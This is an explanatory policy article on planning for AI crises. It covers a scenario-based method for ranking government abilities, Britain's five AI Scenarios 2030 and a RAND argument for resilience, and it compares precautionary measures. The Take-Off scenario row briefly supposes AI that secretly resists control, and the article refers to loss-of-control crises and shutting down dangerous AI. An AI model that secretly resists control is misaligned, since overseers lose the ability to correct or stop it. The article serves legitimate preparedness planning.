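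Ranking risks by likelihood has failed before. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that spreads from people without symptoms, as Covid-19 did. Britain's main security risk assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away.

In the first of the method's three steps, planners collect scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only the crises they already have in mind, they vary three yes-or-no features within each class, which gives eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the features are whether someone intends the harm, whether many people have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Variety matters because the choice of scenarios shapes the plans. On an American list from the 2000s, 12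 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism, and the resulting plans were weighted towards it too.

Next they list abilities a government might use, each pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". For each scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions about the ability: whether the crisis requires it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The raters then score how effective the ability would be and how much its use would harm others.

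Finally, planners apply a decision rule to the ratings, such as counting the scenarios in which an ability helps without doing severe harm, or counting only those in which it would change the outcome. Because the ratings stay the same, a government can try several rules with little extra work and see which abilities do well under most of them.

In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were the top two abilities under nearly every rule. The main exception was the rule that counts only decisive abilities, because coordination often helps but is seldom enough. Mobilising institutions was decisive in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use.

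The gap between what a crisis demanded and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological attacks (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing agencies can handle some of the response.

Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities at once. This complicates the usual advice to keep spending until the next unit costs more than it is worth. If each of the 12 abilities works 90% of the time, independently, all 12 work together only 28% of the time. Making one of them perfect raises that to 31%, while improving all of them to 95% raises it to 54%. A government that considers the abilities one at a time might wrongly conclude that none is worth funding.

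These results are very preliminary. The team itself rated the abilities, and it covered only 13 of the 65, each at most twice. Its "no-regret" rule is also narrower than the name suggests, because every scenario in the collection is a crisis. An ability can top the list and still be useless if no AI crisis ever happens.

The pilot's first two steps require so few resources that they are worth taking almost regardless of the ratings. A government should decide now which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, and check its working contacts with AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators. Officials had to build such networks during the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic.

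### Britain's five scenarios

Officials need a wider set of scenarios to test plans against futures without a crisis. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the British Government Office for Science in June 2026, offers five, built from six uncertainties: AI's capability, who has access to it, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation.

| Scenario | AI compared with people in 2030 | What happens |
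|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little extra growth, few job losses and most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Cheap open models spread widely, and attackers outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom, with people still overseeing most work |
| Transformation Economy | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Many office workers lose their jobs, and profits go abroad |
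| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Rapid growth and an arms race, with AI that secretly resists control |

The office defines AGI as human-level performance or better across most cognitive tasks, so AGI exists by 2030 in the last three scenarios. The office gives the scenarios no probabilities and expects the real future to combine parts of several, so the share of scenarios with AGI is not an estimate of its likelihood. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes.

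Departments can use the scenarios in three ways. In backcasting, they describe a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress testing, they check an existing plan against each scenario to find where it would fail. They can also add a shock, such as the discovery that a safety check everybody trusted doesn't work.

A plan to modernise the computers that pay unemployment benefits would pass most of a stress test. In the Transformation Economy scenario, only half of the workers whom AI replaces find new jobs, so the state must pay many more people quickly. In Slow Burn, few people need benefits because of AI, but the new system would still help in an ordinary recession and could later be used to pay a negative income tax. But if the plan relied on income tax to fund the benefits, it would run short of money in Transformation Economy just as claims rose.

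Britain's health department adapted the scenarios but kept only the three with advanced AI, reasoning that the important question for health care was how the country would use such AI, not whether it would exist. Dropping the others makes the exercise easier but the results less robust. For example, if the department trained fewer radiologists because it expected AI to read scans, it would regret this most in Slow Burn, one of the scenarios it dropped.

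Mengesha and colleagues compared their crises with the five British scenarios and found that each crisis could occur in at least two of them, but only about 14% of the crises fitted the Slow Burn scenario. Their list of abilities is therefore mostly a plan for futures in which AI keeps improving.

### Resilience as a national advantage

The value of measures that help people withstand accidents should depend less on which scenario occurs. In a July 2026 RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson argued that these measures could also help a country compete. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", Jackson expects accidents to keep happening however careful developers are, because companies are now connecting AI agents to many complicated systems that leave little time to correct a mistake.

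A country's net gain from AI is then the benefit minus the cost of accidents. In Jackson's illustration, a country that gets advanced AI late but has 5% lower accident costs eventually overtakes the country that got it first. Whether this happens within a useful time depends on how large those costs are. In the table, AI brings each country a benefit of 100 a year, and the first country has a three-year lead.

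| Accident costs for the first country, per year | First country's net gain per year | Later country's net gain per year | Time the later country needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | 540 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | Under 7 years |
| 103 | −3 | 2.15 | Already ahead when it starts |

Resilience therefore determines who wins the race only if accidents destroy most of what AI produces. Jackson describes the costs of AI accidents so far as relatively modest, which is closest to the first row of the table, so winning the race is a weak argument for resilience unless accidents get much worse.

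The case for resilience as protection is much stronger. Better defences against disease work whether a virus came from an AI, a laboratory or an animal. They also help before anyone knows who is to blame, like the backup systems in RAND's crisis exercises.

Many measures are ordinary precautions. A person who lets an AI agent manage their money can keep some in an account the agent cannot reach. A firm can limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour, so a mistake produces 20 unwanted deliveries instead of 20,000. A power company can keep the equipment and staff needed to run its network by hand. City officials can find out now whether they can legally cut off a data centre that is disrupting the grid, and whether they could disconnect one customer's AI without shutting down everyone else's.

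Such fallbacks still cost money, as Jackson acknowledges. A power company that keeps engineers on the payroll in case its AI fails gives up part of the saving that made the AI attractive. If the AI never fails and no storm or hacker ever disables it, that money is wasted.

### Measures compared

The table starts with the measures that would be most useful without AGI. The lead times are rough estimates based on official deadlines and how long similar work has taken.

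| Measure | Lead time | Use if AGI never comes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing insecure public software | Months | High, because hackers already attack it | Staff time and interrupted services |
| Detecting disease outbreaks early | Years | High, against natural diseases | Continuous public spending |
| Modernising benefit payments | Two years or more | High, in ordinary recessions | New computers and staff training |
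| Keeping manual fallbacks for power, water and communications | Months to years | High, in storms and ordinary breakdowns | Staff and equipment that are usually idle |
| Choosing a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis | Weeks to months | Moderate, since present AI also causes incidents | Officials' time and disputes between departments |
| Hiring experts and testing models | One to several years | Moderate, for buying and regulating present AI | Specialists whom other employers also need |
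| Requiring incident reports and protecting whistleblowers | One to two years | Moderate, for learning from present accidents | Company staff time and the risk of leaked secrets |
| Protecting model weights against the most capable states | Several years | Low to moderate, depending on how capable models become | Expensive buildings and slower research |
| Being able to shut down dangerous AI across many data centres | Several years | Low | Misuse by a government, or a mistaken shutdown |
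| Licensing all frontier models strictly | A year or more | Low | Delayed products and a rule that is hard to remove |
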